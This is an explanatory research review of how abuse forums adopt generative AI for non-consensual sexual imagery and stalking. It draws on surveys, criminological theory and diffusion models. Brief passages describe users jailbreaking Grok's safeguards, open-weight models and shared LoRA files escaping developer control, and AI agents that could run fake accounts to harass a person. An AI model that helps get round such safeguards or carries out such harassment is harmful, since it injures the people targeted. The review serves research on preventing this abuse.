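# How organized abuse networks adopt and share new generative tools

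## What abuse networks are and what spreads through them

An abuse network is a set of people who exchange targets, tools, advice or approval for harming others. It may be a closed group with fixed membership or an open forum where strangers come and go. Its members stalk partners, harass people they have singled out, or make and trade sexual images of classmates, colleagues and celebrities. Many learned how from one another, and they now also share generative AI, which is software that produces pictures, video, speech or text on request.

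An exchange from October 2025 shows the process on a small scale. A newcomer to a long-running thread on 4chan, a forum where posters are anonymous by default, asked for a guide to preparing pictures for training an image model and for a copy of a second guide. A teacher (here, a member who supplies guides, files or help) replied with a tutorial and later a saved copy of the second guide. The newcomer thanked the teacher and later posted a first AI-made sexual image of a real person. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) presents the exchange as typical. The researchers collected 282,154 comments from 4chan between June and November 2025, and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, and analyzed the text without opening any images.

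Tools, techniques and norms can pass between people in a conversation like this. A tool is something a person can copy, download or buy: an image model, an app, a tracking device. A technique is knowledge of how to use a tool, in this case how to prepare the pictures. A norm is a shared view of what is acceptable or admirable, and is harder to spot because it shows mainly in what nobody objects to. The newcomer asked for help making such images and got it. On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a commercial undressing service (a website, app or bot that turns an ordinary photograph into a sexual image), and only one contained the word "consent". Norms also cover the tools themselves. On 4chan, nearly 90 percent of reactions to shared add-on files for image models were positive, while 30 percent of reactions to links to commercial products were negative.

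Techniques can spread without any new tool. Sugiura, Button and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Misuse as a Facilitator of Domestic Abuse*, studied 146 cases from the British press and interviewed 21 providers of domestic abuse services. One provider described a man who learned his former partner's address from her food-delivery account, because she had not thought to change that password. Another described how abusers get passwords by arguing that a partner with nothing to hide would hand them over. That argument is a norm, and people can pick it up from others as easily as an app. Withdrawing an app may therefore achieve less than it seems to, because people who knew how to watch a partner will still know how, and will still think they have a right to.

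### Four kinds of community

The most useful way to distinguish abuse networks is by what holds them together. In advice forums for suspicious partners, it is a shared worry. Someone who believes a spouse is cheating asks how to check, and people who have had the same suspicion reply. Sugiura and colleagues describe perpetrators with the same preoccupation, some of whom set up fake accounts to test whether a partner would cheat. The tools can be found on the open web. Sugiura and colleagues gathered 1,654 of them from 330 websites using ordinary web searches that excluded the dark web.

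Posts sharing sexual images made up about 40 percent of the 4chan data, and general discussion made up another 36 percent. Most requests were for images of famous women. Software that Medeiros and colleagues trained to label the posts marked 6,098 as requests for images of a celebrity and 190 as requests for images of a private person.

Members of a harassment group may have little in common except their target. They pool information about that person and take turns tormenting them, and when they lose interest, the group must find another target or it dissolves. Markets are held together by money. A seller of spyware or fake images need not have any feelings about the victim, and the same may be true of the people who advertise for the seller. Two thirds of the Reddit submissions that mentioned an undressing service contained a referral link, which earns the poster credits when somebody new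 signs up.

Real communities mix these types, and "organized" is a strong word for most of them. Only 391 people used a name on 4chan, and they wrote 12,069 of the 282,154 comments. The rest, more than 95 percent, carried no lasting identity. Members post the same links to guides whenever a new thread opens, so a newcomer can find them even if everyone who wrote them has left. The forum works badly as a place to order an image. Of 26,523 requests, 96.3 percent got no reply containing an image, a file or a guide. The real rate of service is probably somewhat better, because this count misses providers who posted the image without replying to the request.

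Much abuse also happens outside forums. The interview study *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* covered ten perpetrators, all of whom had made and shared sexual fakes. Most often they had sent the images directly to the victim, to the victim's friends and family, or to their own friends in private chats. A sample of ten is weak evidence of how common private sharing is, but a researcher who watched only public forums would have missed most of what these perpetrators did.

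### Targeted harassment

Targeted harassment here means hostile conduct toward a person who has been singled out, where the conduct is either repeated or keeps doing harm after a single act, as a published image does. Mass fraud is different because its victims are interchangeable. Someone who sends the same romantic script to ten thousand strangers does not care which of them answers. General online hostility is also different. It consists of insults aimed at whole groups or at whoever is on the other side of an argument, and it tends to end when the argument does. Some cases are harder to classify. A stranger who threatens to publish a teenager's nude pictures unless paid wants money, as a fraudster does, but the threat works only because it is personal.

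The distinction matters for forecasting, because a tool that makes fraud cheaper at scale may be of little use to a man fixated on one woman. It also matters for measurement, because a count of separate offences will miss abuse that is visible only as a pattern. The individual acts in Sugiura and colleagues' material often look trivial, or were lawful at the time. In England and Wales in 2021, for example, breaking into someone's account was a crime, but setting up a fake account in their name was not, although it could form part of a harassment case.

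### What generative AI adds

Synthetic intimate imagery is AI-made sexual images or video of a real person, produced without consent. People skilled with photo-editing software could already fake such images, but according to Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow (2026), in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse*, a highly realistic result now takes very little expertise. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of such images on the social network X, also describes lower costs and technical barriers.

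For video, the classic method is face-swapping, which puts the target's face on a performer in an existing film. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) also lists lip-syncing and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Text is less visible but may matter as much to a stalker. Fake accounts were already a favourite method in 2021 because many perpetrators lacked the skill to break into real ones, but someone had to write every message. A language model can write them in any quantity and imitate a style. An AI agent, which carries out tasks of many steps by itself, could also look for information about a person, run the accounts and send the messages, and it could continue after a lone harasser would have given up.

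These statements describe what the technology permits. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts helped produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) regard the use of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate imagery as well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

Who can stop a given use of a model depends largely on where the model runs. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights. If a developer publishes that file, anyone can download this "open-weight" model and run it on their own machine, where the developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back. A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that adapts an image model to a particular person or style. Making one takes some work and some photographs, but the finished file is easy to copy, so one maker can supply a whole forum. Medeiros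 and colleagues found links to 156 LoRAs in the guides that 4chan members passed around, covering 141 famous women and no men.

A hosted product, by contrast, runs on a company's computers, and people use it through a website, an app or a chatbot. The company can see the requests and can build in safeguards, which are restrictions meant to block harmful ones. For instance, the model may be trained to refuse them, or a separate filter may check the finished picture. A jailbreak is a way of getting the product to ignore its safeguards. Hosted products are not always restricted, though. Undressing services are also hosted, and their operators sell exactly what a safeguard would block.

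Grok, a chatbot hosted by the company xAI, accounted for 12.9 percent of the model mentions in the 4chan data, and Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, accounted for 11.7 percent. Medeiros and colleagues classify both as jailbroken general-purpose models. That label makes sense for Grok, whose users have to get past the company's safeguards, but not for Stable Diffusion when someone runs it at home. Better safeguards on hosted products won't affect that person.

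### How many people are affected

Nobody knows precisely how common deepfake abuse is. The review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* calls research on prevalence scant and notes that researchers often count AI fakes together with other kinds of image abuse. Existing surveys give very different figures, and much of the difference comes from what they asked and whom they asked.

The best source on adults is a survey of 16,693 people in ten countries, which the polling firm YouGov carried out in mid-2023. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, report that 22.6 percent said that since they turned 18, someone had taken, created, stolen or shared a nude or sexual image of them without permission, or had threatened to share one. The 8.0 percent counted under "created" said someone had digitally altered their face or body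 to show them in a nude or sexual way. But the 2024 paper by Umbach and colleagues, based on the same survey, puts victims of "deepfake pornography" at 2.2 percent.

Both numbers are right. To get the lower one, the researchers asked people who had reported altered images whether the material was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. This excluded still pictures, which are what undressing services usually produce. The 8.0 percent includes old-fashioned photo editing. Since 1.2 percent said that someone had made a deepfake video of them, the share of adults who knew by 2023 of any AI-made sexual image of themselves should lie between 1.2 and 8.0 percent, assuming that they could tell how it was made. That range is wide, and it is dated because image generation has changed so quickly.

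Surveys of young people are more recent than those of adults. The table compares the adult figures with those from *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) by Thorn, an American child-protection nonprofit; *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) by UNICEF; *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and media; and *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) by Steel. The wording is paraphrased.

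| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults, ten countries, mid-2023 | Someone altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way, since age 18 | 8.0% |
| Umbach and colleagues | The same adults | Someone made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake sexual video of them, since age 18 | 2.2% |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | They were direct victims of deepfake nudes | 6% |
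| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12–17 in each of 11 countries | Someone turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year | Up to 4%, depending on country |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 US teenagers aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | They had seen sexual content, which they believed AI-made, of themselves or people they know | About 11% |
| Steel | 557 US teenagers aged 13–17, January 2025 | Someone made a nude AI image of them without consent, at least once | 36.3% |

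The figure in the last row is hard to accept. Steel recruited through a commercial panel and, as the ethics board required, let parents see the questions first. Of 9,098 parents, 967 agreed. Families who agree to such a survey may well be unusual, as Steel acknowledges. Steel also excluded another 264 respondents who gave an age outside the range, which is a reason to doubt the panel's quality. Still, there are similar figures elsewhere. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites a Spanish survey in which one in five young people said that someone had made AI nudes of them before they turned 18. It also reports that 13 percent of teenagers in England had "experienced" nude deepfakes, which could mean appearing in, receiving or only seeing one.

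Thorn's 6 percent is the most defensible single figure for planners to use for American teenagers. Common Sense Media's 11 percent (24 percent of the 44 percent who had seen any such content) includes pictures of friends, and its definition extends to revealing clothing. UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million children in a year applies national survey rates to population data, so it has all the uncertainty of those surveys.

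Official records will stay far below any of these figures. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* reports that 62 percent of non-victims said they would tell a parent, but only 34 percent of victims had. Medeiros and colleagues cite a tally of school cases since 2023 covering nearly 90 schools in 28 countries and at least 600 identified victims.

Victim counts also don't measure harm. Men reported altered images more often than women did, 9.4 against 6.6 percent, even though the forums' targets are almost all female. This may be partly because the question also covers pranks. Across all five kinds of image abuse, men were more likely to call the experience funny or flattering, and one Australian man put his down to "army boys" having a laugh, while women reported more fear, humiliation and damage to their mental health.

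The surveys also don't show how much of the abuse comes from abuse networks. Almost half of the adult victims in Umbach and colleagues' survey named a current or former partner as the perpetrator, but a victim can rarely know whether that partner learned the method in a forum, from a friend or from an advertisement.

People who have to prepare for this abuse or reduce it therefore face two practical questions that they cannot answer from victim surveys. One is which tools abuse networks will adopt next. Adoption here means repeated use of a tool for abuse, not talk about it or a single trial. By that standard, the newcomer of October 2025 had not yet adopted any tool when the first image was posted.

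The other question is what slows uptake. If a forum closes and its members take the same guides to a new one, the closure has displaced the activity. Suppression is a lasting fall in total activity compared with what would have happened had the forum stayed open. It is much harder to demonstrate because no one can observe that alternative.

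## How offenders learn from one another

Anyone forecasting which tool will catch on next, or what would slow it down, needs some idea of how a method passes from one person to another. Criminologists debated this long before the internet, mostly in relation to young thieves and gang members, and marketing researchers have studied much the same process among buyers of household appliances. Their theories differ on what a newcomer needs from other people, so they lead to different forecasts for a new tool.

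### Methods, rewards and excuses

The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland held that people learn crime as they learn anything else, by communicating with others, mainly in small groups that matter to them. *Differential Association Theory*, by Rowan and McGuire, sets out the nine propositions of this theory with a commentary. According to Sutherland, people learn techniques together with the motives and rationalizations for using them. They offend when the attitudes they have absorbed in favor of breaking the law outweigh those against it. Contacts have more influence when they are frequent and long-standing, and when the learner looks up to the other person.

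If this is right, a new tool should spread through existing friendships, because a newcomer needs more than a link to it. They also need to hear from someone whose opinion matters to them that using it is fine. An undressing service takes hardly any skill to use, so the main thing a group can still teach is that using it is acceptable. Uptake should then depend less on the tool's quality than on how much approval people already find around them.

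Sutherland's emphasis on intimate groups is hard to apply to 4chan, where most commenters have no lasting name and a newcomer cannot know who is experienced and respected. Daniel Glaser later loosened the theory by arguing that people also learn from those they identify with. As the University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Social Learning Theories* summarizes the point, not all learning is face-to-face. This lets the theory cover forums but makes it very broad, because if any admired stranger counts as an associate, it is hard to imagine an offender without one. Sutherland also left it unclear how to measure the attitudes offenders learn, and a researcher who infers those attitudes from the offence cannot then use them to explain it.

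Robert Burgess and Ronald Akers drew on operant conditioning, the branch of psychology that explains behavior by its consequences, to try to explain how the learning works (Krohn, Massey and Skinner, 1987). The mature version, Akers's social learning theory, has four components, which the textbook chapter *Learning Theories* lists as differential associations, definitions (Sutherland's word for the attitudes), differential reinforcement and imitation. Reinforcement is the important addition. Someone may first try a tool because others do, but will keep using it only if it brings a reward, such as praise, a convincing picture or a frightened reply from the victim. Akers's theory therefore gives a reason to distinguish trying a tool from adopting it.

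Predicting behavior from this theory still requires data on rewards. Most requests on 4chan seem to go unanswered, which should lead requesters to give up or learn to make the images themselves. But in conditioning experiments, behavior that was rewarded occasionally can last longer after the rewards stop than behavior that was rewarded regularly, so some requesters may keep asking. Researchers would need to follow individual requesters over time to learn which effect is stronger.

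Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, thought it more likely that delinquents accept the ordinary rules and learn excuses for breaking them than that they grow up in a subculture that inverts respectable values, as was popularly believed. Many delinquents feel guilty when caught, they often admire honest people, they spare certain victims (friends, or a church of their own faith), and they depend on adults who condemn what they do. The table lists the five kinds of excuse with the slogans from 1957. The last column gives invented examples of how each excuse might sound among people who make sexual fakes.

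| Technique | Slogan | Possible form today |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I didn't mean it." | The app made the picture |
| Denial of injury | "I didn't really hurt anybody." | Everyone can tell that it's fake |
| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming to them." | She cheated on him |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "Everybody's picking on me." | The companies that complain make money from sex too |
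| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I didn't do it for myself." | A friend asked for it |

Sykes and Matza argued that excuses can come before an act as well as after it, and can make the act possible. If so, a tool whose use is easy to excuse should spread faster than an equally good tool whose use is not. Synthetic images are well suited to the excuse they called "denial of injury", the claim that no one was really hurt. Sykes and Matza also thought that offenders feel less guilt when the victim is absent or unknown. That fits a boy who tries an app on a photograph of an actress much better than it fits a stalker, who knows his victim and may want her to suffer.

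Sykes and Matza acknowledged in 1957 that the evidence for their theory was thin. Forum posts are hard to use as further evidence because they rarely show whether the excuse or the act came first. The word "consent" is also nearly absent from Reddit posts about undressing services, which is puzzling because people who felt a need to excuse themselves might be expected to argue about consent at least sometimes. Perhaps they use other words, or settled the matter earlier. Sykes and Matza also allowed that some offenders may be so cut off from disapproval that they need no excuse.

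### Whether a tool fits

These theories concern the learner and don't explain much about why people choose one tool over another. The sociologist Everett Rogers addressed this question in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), drawing on studies of topics such as farmers' use of new seed. He argued that innovations spread faster when people see them as better than what they have, compatible with how they live, simple, and easy to try, and when their results are easy to see. Richet applies this approach to crime in *How to Become a Cybercriminal?*, describing cybercrime as compatible with young adults' way of life and requiring little knowledge. The same criteria suggest that undressing services will spread quickly and that training one's own image model will remain uncommon.

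Rogers also sorted adopters into categories, starting with the first 2.5 percent ("innovators") and the next 13.5 percent ("early adopters"). These percentages are a poor basis for forecasts because they come from dividing a bell curve at fixed distances from the average adoption time, and researchers can assign people to categories only after the spread is complete.

Whether a new tool is compatible with a group depends on what the group already values. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of AI in underground cybercrime forums, therefore uses the media scholar Roger Silverstone's concept of "domestication". Users fit a new technology into the meanings, values and practices they already have, and these shape how they use it. Hackers like to take technology apart and respect people who are good at it. Hughes and colleagues therefore expected generative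 AI to attract them as a thing to experiment with, but also to threaten members whose standing rests on hard-won skill.

The same tool can thus be welcome in one community and despised in another. 4chan users received shared add-on files more warmly than commercial links, which is compatible with this, since hobbyists may well value what other members make and give away. But people dislike advertisements everywhere, and ruling out that simpler explanation would require seeing how the forum reacts to a free hosted tool that nobody is promoting.

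Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, largely sets aside where motives come from and describes an offence as a crime script, the sequence of steps an offender has to take. The idea comes from research on how people understand stories. People know the script for a restaurant, for example, which is to enter, get a table, order, eat, pay and leave. A crime script covers preparation, entry to the setting, the main act and the aftermath, and each step makes the next one possible.

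A rough script for sexual fakes might be to choose a target, obtain photographs, make the image, send or post it, and deal with what follows. An undressing service shortens the image-making scene. Abuse should rise sharply when the service appears if that scene was what stopped people, but much less if they were held back by fear of being found out. Which of these matters more probably differs between targets. Photographs of a celebrity are easy to find and she will probably never learn who made the fake, whereas a schoolboy who targets a classmate has much to fear from the aftermath. Differences of this kind are why Cornish warned against grouping offences too early.

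Cornish adds that scripts grow as offenders overcome obstacles. Unlike beginners, experienced offenders have alternatives ready when something goes wrong, so removing a tool should stop more beginners than experts. Cornish also distinguishes knowing facts about a procedure from being able to carry it out, which takes practice. Counting downloads of a guide will therefore overstate the number of people who can do what it describes.

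### From experiment to business

Some people build and sell the tools that others use. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) analyzes cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship and describes six stages that a new kind of crime passes through to become large. An undressing service can illustrate these stages.

The process starts with preconditions, in this case image models that others have developed and countless photographs online. Entrepreneurs then face barriers to entry, such as the skill and computing power needed to turn a model into a working service. Those who overcome them look for pathways to scale, such as a website that requires only a photograph from the customer, or paying users to recruit others. Bottlenecks then slow growth. Hughes and colleagues stress those in routine work such as administration, customer management and turning the proceeds into usable money.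 Growth also depends on weak defence, where companies and the police are absent or ineffective. Finally, the market becomes saturated, and competitors fight over the same customers and resources until growth stops.

This is more useful as a checklist than as a timetable, because defenders can intervene at any point and a service may run into payment problems on its first day. The checklist directs attention to the stage that is holding a tool back now. For example, a better image model changes little if the operators cannot take payments.

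The framework also gives a reason to expect most new criminal tools to fail. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime gangs as tech startups*, a summary on a security research blog, compares the criminals' position to running a start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Criminals cannot raise venture capital, so they must fund every experiment from profits. Hughes and colleagues add that information spreads poorly among criminals, that rivals are predatory, and that legitimate technology firms compete for the same talent. They conclude that criminals rarely invent anything fundamental and are much better at adapting mature products.

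Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A "sophisticated attack"?* that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, because the people involved have incentives to describe quite ordinary events that way. A forecaster who believes these reports will look for exceptionally skilled offenders and may overlook a mainstream product that anyone can misuse.

The six stages explain the behavior of sellers better than that of users. A man who torments one woman has no need to scale up and nothing to sell, though he may still depend on a seller who needs to scale up.

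### The Bass model

None of these accounts says how fast a tool will spread. The standard mathematical model comes from marketing, where Frank Bass published it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven household products. It is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, and 1 − F is the share who have not. Each person who has not yet adopted does so at a rate of p + qF. The constant p represents outside influence, such as advertising or news reports, which does not depend on how many others have adopted. The constant q represents imitation, whose effect grows with the number of existing users. In *The Bass Model*, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn describe the qF term as favorable word of mouth.

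Suppose that 1,000 members of an invented community will eventually use a new tool, that p is 0.01 per month and that q is 0.4. In the beginning there is nobody to imitate, and people adopt at a rate of about 10 a month. As users accumulate, imitation speeds things up. Later it slows down again because few people are left. New adoption peaks when F reaches (q − p)/2q, which is about 49 percent here, and the time of the peak is

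t = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(40) / 0.41 ≈ 9 months

Halving q from 0.4 to 0.2, with p unchanged, could represent moderators deleting most of the guides. Raising p to 0.1, with q still at 0.4, could represent a large advertising campaign.

| | p = 0.01, q = 0.4 | p = 0.01, q = 0.2 | p = 0.1, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month of the peak | 9.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| New users per month at the peak | 105 | 55 | 156 |
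| Users after 6 months | 207 | 107 | 792 |
| Users after 12 months | 768 | 352 | 988 |
| Users after 24 months | 998 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Eventual users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is the same in every case because, as long as p is above zero and q is not negative, the right-hand side of the equation stays positive until F equals 1. Everyone who is going to adopt therefore does so eventually. The constants p and q determine when, and the total of 1,000 is a starting assumption.

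The apparent effect of an intervention therefore depends on when it is evaluated. After one year, there would be 352 users instead of 768, but after four years the difference would be about one person. The moderators' work would still have some value, because it would delay the average user's start by 5.9 months, which comes to roughly 5,900 fewer months of use across the community. To get a lasting reduction, they would have to lower the number of people who ever want the tool or can ever get it, and the basic model doesn't explain what determines that number.

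The constants in the example are roughly in line with those for ordinary products, for which *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives averages of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. But researchers usually estimate such values from yearly sales. Using them per month assumes that a free tool spreads through a forum twelve times as fast as a new appliance spreads through a country, which is plausible but only a guess.

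### Peers or opportunity

The shape of an adoption curve cannot show whether offenders learned from their peers or simply had the opportunity, so q and p in a Bass model cannot be read as measures of the two. Suppose people who never talk to each other each start using a tool once it becomes easy enough for them. If the tool gets steadily easier, and most people have a middling tolerance for difficulty, adoption will be slow at first, then fast, then slow again. A Bass curve would fit well, with a large q, even though nobody imitated anybody.

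Studies of individuals have a similar problem. Rowan and McGuire cite research in which having delinquent friends helps to explain when people start offending, how often they do it and whether they stop. But people also choose their friends, and those already inclined to offend may choose delinquent ones. This selection must be strong in an abuse forum, since hardly anyone finds a thread of sexual fakes by accident and then asks for a tutorial. The newcomer who asked 4chan for a guide in October 2025 already wanted to make the images. The forum clearly supplied technique, and it may also have supplied approval.

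Better evidence would come from cases in which either the forums or the tools change, but not both. If a forum disappears while the tools stay available, a peer-learning theory predicts that use will fall, at least until members regroup. If a popular product starts making sexual images for anyone who asks, an opportunity theory predicts an immediate jump in use, including among people who have never seen an abuse forum. Hughes and colleagues distinguish tools that do harm "out of the box", citing Grok's image generator in early 2026, from those that need specialist adaptation. That distinction probably resolves much of the dispute, because users need more teaching when a tool takes more work, while price and access should matter most when it takes almost none.

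Rational choice and belonging are harder to separate. In Cornish's account, offenders pursue goals and respond to risk, effort and reward, so they should switch when an easier tool becomes available. Offenders who want respect may keep using the harder tool because its difficulty earns them that respect. Hughes and colleagues report that newcomers to cybercrime value the social connections as much as the knowledge, which favors belonging. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, favors rational choice. It describes an illicit economy that has become industrialized and depends on shared infrastructure, and excitement is a poor explanation for why people do the work of maintaining servers.

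The teacher who helped the 4chan newcomer got only thanks. Defenders of rational choice theory can count thanks as a reward, but the theory fits any behavior if every satisfaction counts as one. A fairer test would be whether teachers continue once newcomers can get the same result from an app and stop thanking them. Rational choice theory in the narrow sense makes no particular prediction here, because the teachers weren't paid to begin with. If they taught for recognition, many should leave or move on to something the app cannot do.

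### Why sceptical communities don't follow the curve

Hughes and colleagues note that a steady, linear model of diffusion does not account for the scepticism about AI in much of the cybercrime underground. Several of the assumptions that Lilien and colleagues list for the Bass model do not hold in such communities.

The basic model's most important assumption is that each new user makes the remaining people more likely to adopt. In a sceptical forum, each new user may instead post another clumsy result for the experts to ridicule. If q is negative, say −0.02, and p stays at 0.01, the rate p + qF falls to zero when F reaches one half, leaving 500 of the 1,000 potential users who never adopt. So the finding that nothing changes the eventual total holds only where word of mouth is favorable. Ridicule can lower the total, and so, presumably, can anything else that gives a tool a bad name among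 potential users.

The model also assumes that everyone can come into contact with everyone else. Abuse networks consist of forums, private chats and people who know only each other, and a tool can be routine in one group and unknown in another. Total adoption may therefore rise in several small waves, or stay flat for a long time and then jump when someone shares a guide with another group. A smooth curve fitted to the total would not show how adoption happened in any of the groups.

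The pool of potential users also changes. A free release can bring in people who would never have paid, and a new safeguard can shut out people who were about to start. Forecasters have to estimate the size of the pool early, when they have the least data. Lilien and colleagues say that fitting the curve takes at least four observations of cumulative sales, and that the estimates become good only after several periods of sales. They also warn of a bias toward success, because past data come mostly from products that caught on. This bias is likely to be worse for abuse tools, since a tool that only a few people tried and abandoned will leave little evidence.

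Finally, the model counts first purchases. A sceptical community can make many of these, as members try a tool out of curiosity, complain about it and go back to what they used before. The curve would then show rapid diffusion even though almost no one had adopted the tool.

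## How to measure whether a community has adopted a tool

Counting the posts that mention a tool isn't enough to tell adoption from curiosity. A researcher has to choose communities, sample and sort their posts, read some closely, and then decide how far people have gone from asking about the tool to harming someone with it. The choices at each step can change the answer. Hughes and colleagues describe their choices in unusual detail, including what went wrong, so their study of cybercrime forums is a good worked example.

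### Choosing communities and drawing a sample

A specialized forum is a good place to study how people use a tool, because a large share of its posts will be relevant. It cannot show how widely the tool has spread, since many members joined because of the tool. Even among six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content, Medeiros and colleagues found that the share of submissions mentioning an undressing service ranged from 2.4 to 41.5 percent. To estimate spread, researchers do better to choose communities by what their members do to other people, whatever tools they use. To judge an intervention, they also need communities it did not affect, which they can sometimes combine into a "synthetic control".

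Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched board names, thread titles and posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". If one post matched, they included its whole thread, because replies often make little sense without the posts before them. This produced 808,526 threads up to December 10, 2025. They then dropped every thread that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895.

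That cut removed 88 percent of the threads, which suggests that the search was very loose, since words like "model" and "prompt" have many other uses. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) reports the same problem in public discussions of a code editor. Of 43,761 discussions that contained a keyword, a trained classifier labeled only 57.6 percent as being about AI. One keyword was "Cursor", the name of an AI coding tool but also of something every text editor has.

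A search for product names alone can miss relevant posts, as it would have in the health forum studied in *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026), where members used loose names for AI tools. Abuse forums have their own slang, so a broad search followed by a filter is usually safer, provided someone checks the filter.

The cut-off date also has a drawback, because it excludes any discussion of AI in threads that began earlier. Hughes and colleagues had to assume that forum rules push new subjects into new threads. That assumption would be wrong for a community that keeps adding to the same thread for years.

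### Sorting and reading

Hughes and colleagues first sorted the 97,895 threads with a topic model, software that groups texts with similar content. It found 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. As a check, they looked at six boards on one site that were explicitly about AI, and 43.7 percent of the threads there fit none of the topics. The software needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it is weakest on new subjects, where early adoption would appear. Counts by topic will therefore be too low, and a rise may show up late.

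The researchers also had a language model give each thread one of five labels: someone using AI to write code, such coding in general, AI changing how someone works, AI helping someone get past an obstacle, or something else. The model labeled 97.3 percent "something else" and gave the remaining 2,603 one of the other labels. After reading these, the researchers estimated that roughly 80 percent were relevant, but the finer labels were almost always wrong. A trial run on 100 threads had looked acceptable, partly because the model used the two rarest labels fewer than five times.

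This is a serious failure for studying adoption, because the finer labels were supposed to separate talk from use and use from its effects. The 80 percent figure also excludes relevant threads that the model missed. If 3 percent of the 95,292 rejected threads were relevant, the model would have missed about 2,860, more than the roughly 2,080 it correctly found.

Two researchers read and coded 3,203 threads: the 2,603 flagged ones, 300 random ones spread over forums and dates, and 300 spread over the topics. One of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The flagged threads were longer and more informative, but alone they gave a "wholly misleading" picture because they made writing code with AI look typical. The other samples included more common uses that nobody had told the model to look for.

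However, random samples often miss rare things. If 300 random threads contain no example of some use, it could still occur in about 1 percent of all threads, which here would be nearly 1,000. It therefore makes sense to use the random threads to estimate how common a use is and the flagged ones to learn how it works. An update through July 10, 2026 relies much more on the model, which selected 548 of the 575 threads for close reading, so the update is weaker evidence of what was typical in 2026.

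### Interest, trial, repeated use and harm

Questions, requests and arguments about the news are evidence that people in a community are interested in a tool. Posted results and believable accounts of attempts, including failed ones, are evidence that someone has tried it. Interest can be far more common than trials. Hughes and colleagues, for example, found long threads about chatbots sold for crime in which people mostly speculated or asked for free access.

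Repeated use is harder to establish because a researcher has to recognize the same person on different days. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a 4chan board for adult requests and defined an "active provider" as a named poster of at least five synthetic sexual items. The 61 posters who met this definition had posted about a fifth of all such items. The rule is simple to apply, but it would also count someone who posted five pictures in one evening and then stopped. Requiring posts on several days, some weeks apart, would be a better measure of adoption.

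Medeiros and colleagues point out that anyone who was already making images before their data begin will look like a maker from the first post, so researchers cannot tell when that person started. On anonymous boards, researchers can often count only the output, and a rise may come from one busy person. In Cui and colleagues' data, the most prolific provider posted 780 items.

The number of people targeted is a better measure of harm than the number of images, because many images may show the same woman and a single image can do lasting damage. This count still leaves out whatever a stalker does with a chatbot in private.

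### Why two studies of 4chan disagree about requests

How often people receive the fakes they request matters for forecasting, because a forum that often delivers is in effect a free service. Two studies of 4chan found rates of 0.4 and 22.6 percent. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) gives a third figure, from a model-sharing platform where users offered payment for images, models and add-on files.

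| | Medeiros and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A recurring thread on a general 4chan board | 4chan's board for adult requests | Paid requests on a model-sharing platform |
| Period | June 9 to November 21, 2025 | January 27 to March 8, 2026 | October 15, 2023 to January 30, 2025 |
| Requests | 17,702 for images or video | 16,876 for sexual fakes | 4,847 of all kinds, 323 of them for a real person |
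| What counts as success | A reply to the request that contains media or a resource | A synthetic sexual item in the same thread that shows the same person | The requester awarded the payment |
| Successful | 62 (0.4%) | 3,814 (22.6%) | 84.1% |

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the 4chan figures. Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies. Their software made many errors in labeling the purpose of posts, mostly by leaving labels out, which could hide further successes. They also describe most months as having three successes among 100 to 200 requests, which does not fit a total of 17,702 in less than six months.

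Cui and colleagues matched faces and did not require a reply link. They think the true rate is higher than 22.6 percent because the software fails on unclear faces. It could also be lower, since their rule would count a picture of an actress that someone posted without being asked. But such coincidences cannot explain much of the figure, because requests for private people, whose faces are unlikely to appear in a thread by chance, had a success rate of 21.7 percent.

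The boards also serve different purposes. Members of the recurring thread mainly share and discuss what they have made, while some providers on the request board open threads to invite orders. The studies cover different periods, and image tools may have improved between them. The recurring thread moved to the adult board on November 21, 2025, so some of the same people may appear in both studies. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require applying both definitions to the same posts.

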